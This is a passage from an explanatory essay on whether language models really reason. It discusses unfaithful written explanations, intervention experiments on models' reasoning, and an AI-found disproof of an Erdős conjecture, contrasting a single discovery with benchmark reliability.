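The explanation may also be an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. People often give reasons for a decision that were not what led them to it. Communications of the ACM also cites research in which the written reasoning looked correct but the final answer was wrong, so a correct explanation does not prove that the model used a valid procedure.

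More convincing evidence comes from changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes too. Heyman and Zylberberg's puzzles built around an invented friendship come close to such a test, because what the models wrote, true or false, seems to have influenced their conclusions. Kobrosly changed a model's internal activity and its answers also changed, which is evidence of the same kind. Both results suggest that models derive at least some answers from a representation of the problem, but neither shows that every step in the derivation is valid.

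### What do new proofs add?

The strongest evidence that models can solve new problems comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The model could not have memorized the answer, because nobody knew it. Such a proof also has to combine many definitions and earlier results, and one invalid step can ruin it.

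This rules out the broadest sceptical claim, that models only reproduce solutions from their training data. The model may have recombined familiar techniques, but human mathematicians do that too, and the result still has to follow from its premises.

The proof is much weaker evidence of reliability. A mathematical discovery needs only one successful attempt that others can check, and the failed attempts usually go unreported, whereas every failure lowers the score on a puzzle benchmark. A model that finds a valid argument once in a hundred attempts could make a famous discovery and still score 1% on a test, so a new proof is consistent with a collapse on large puzzles.
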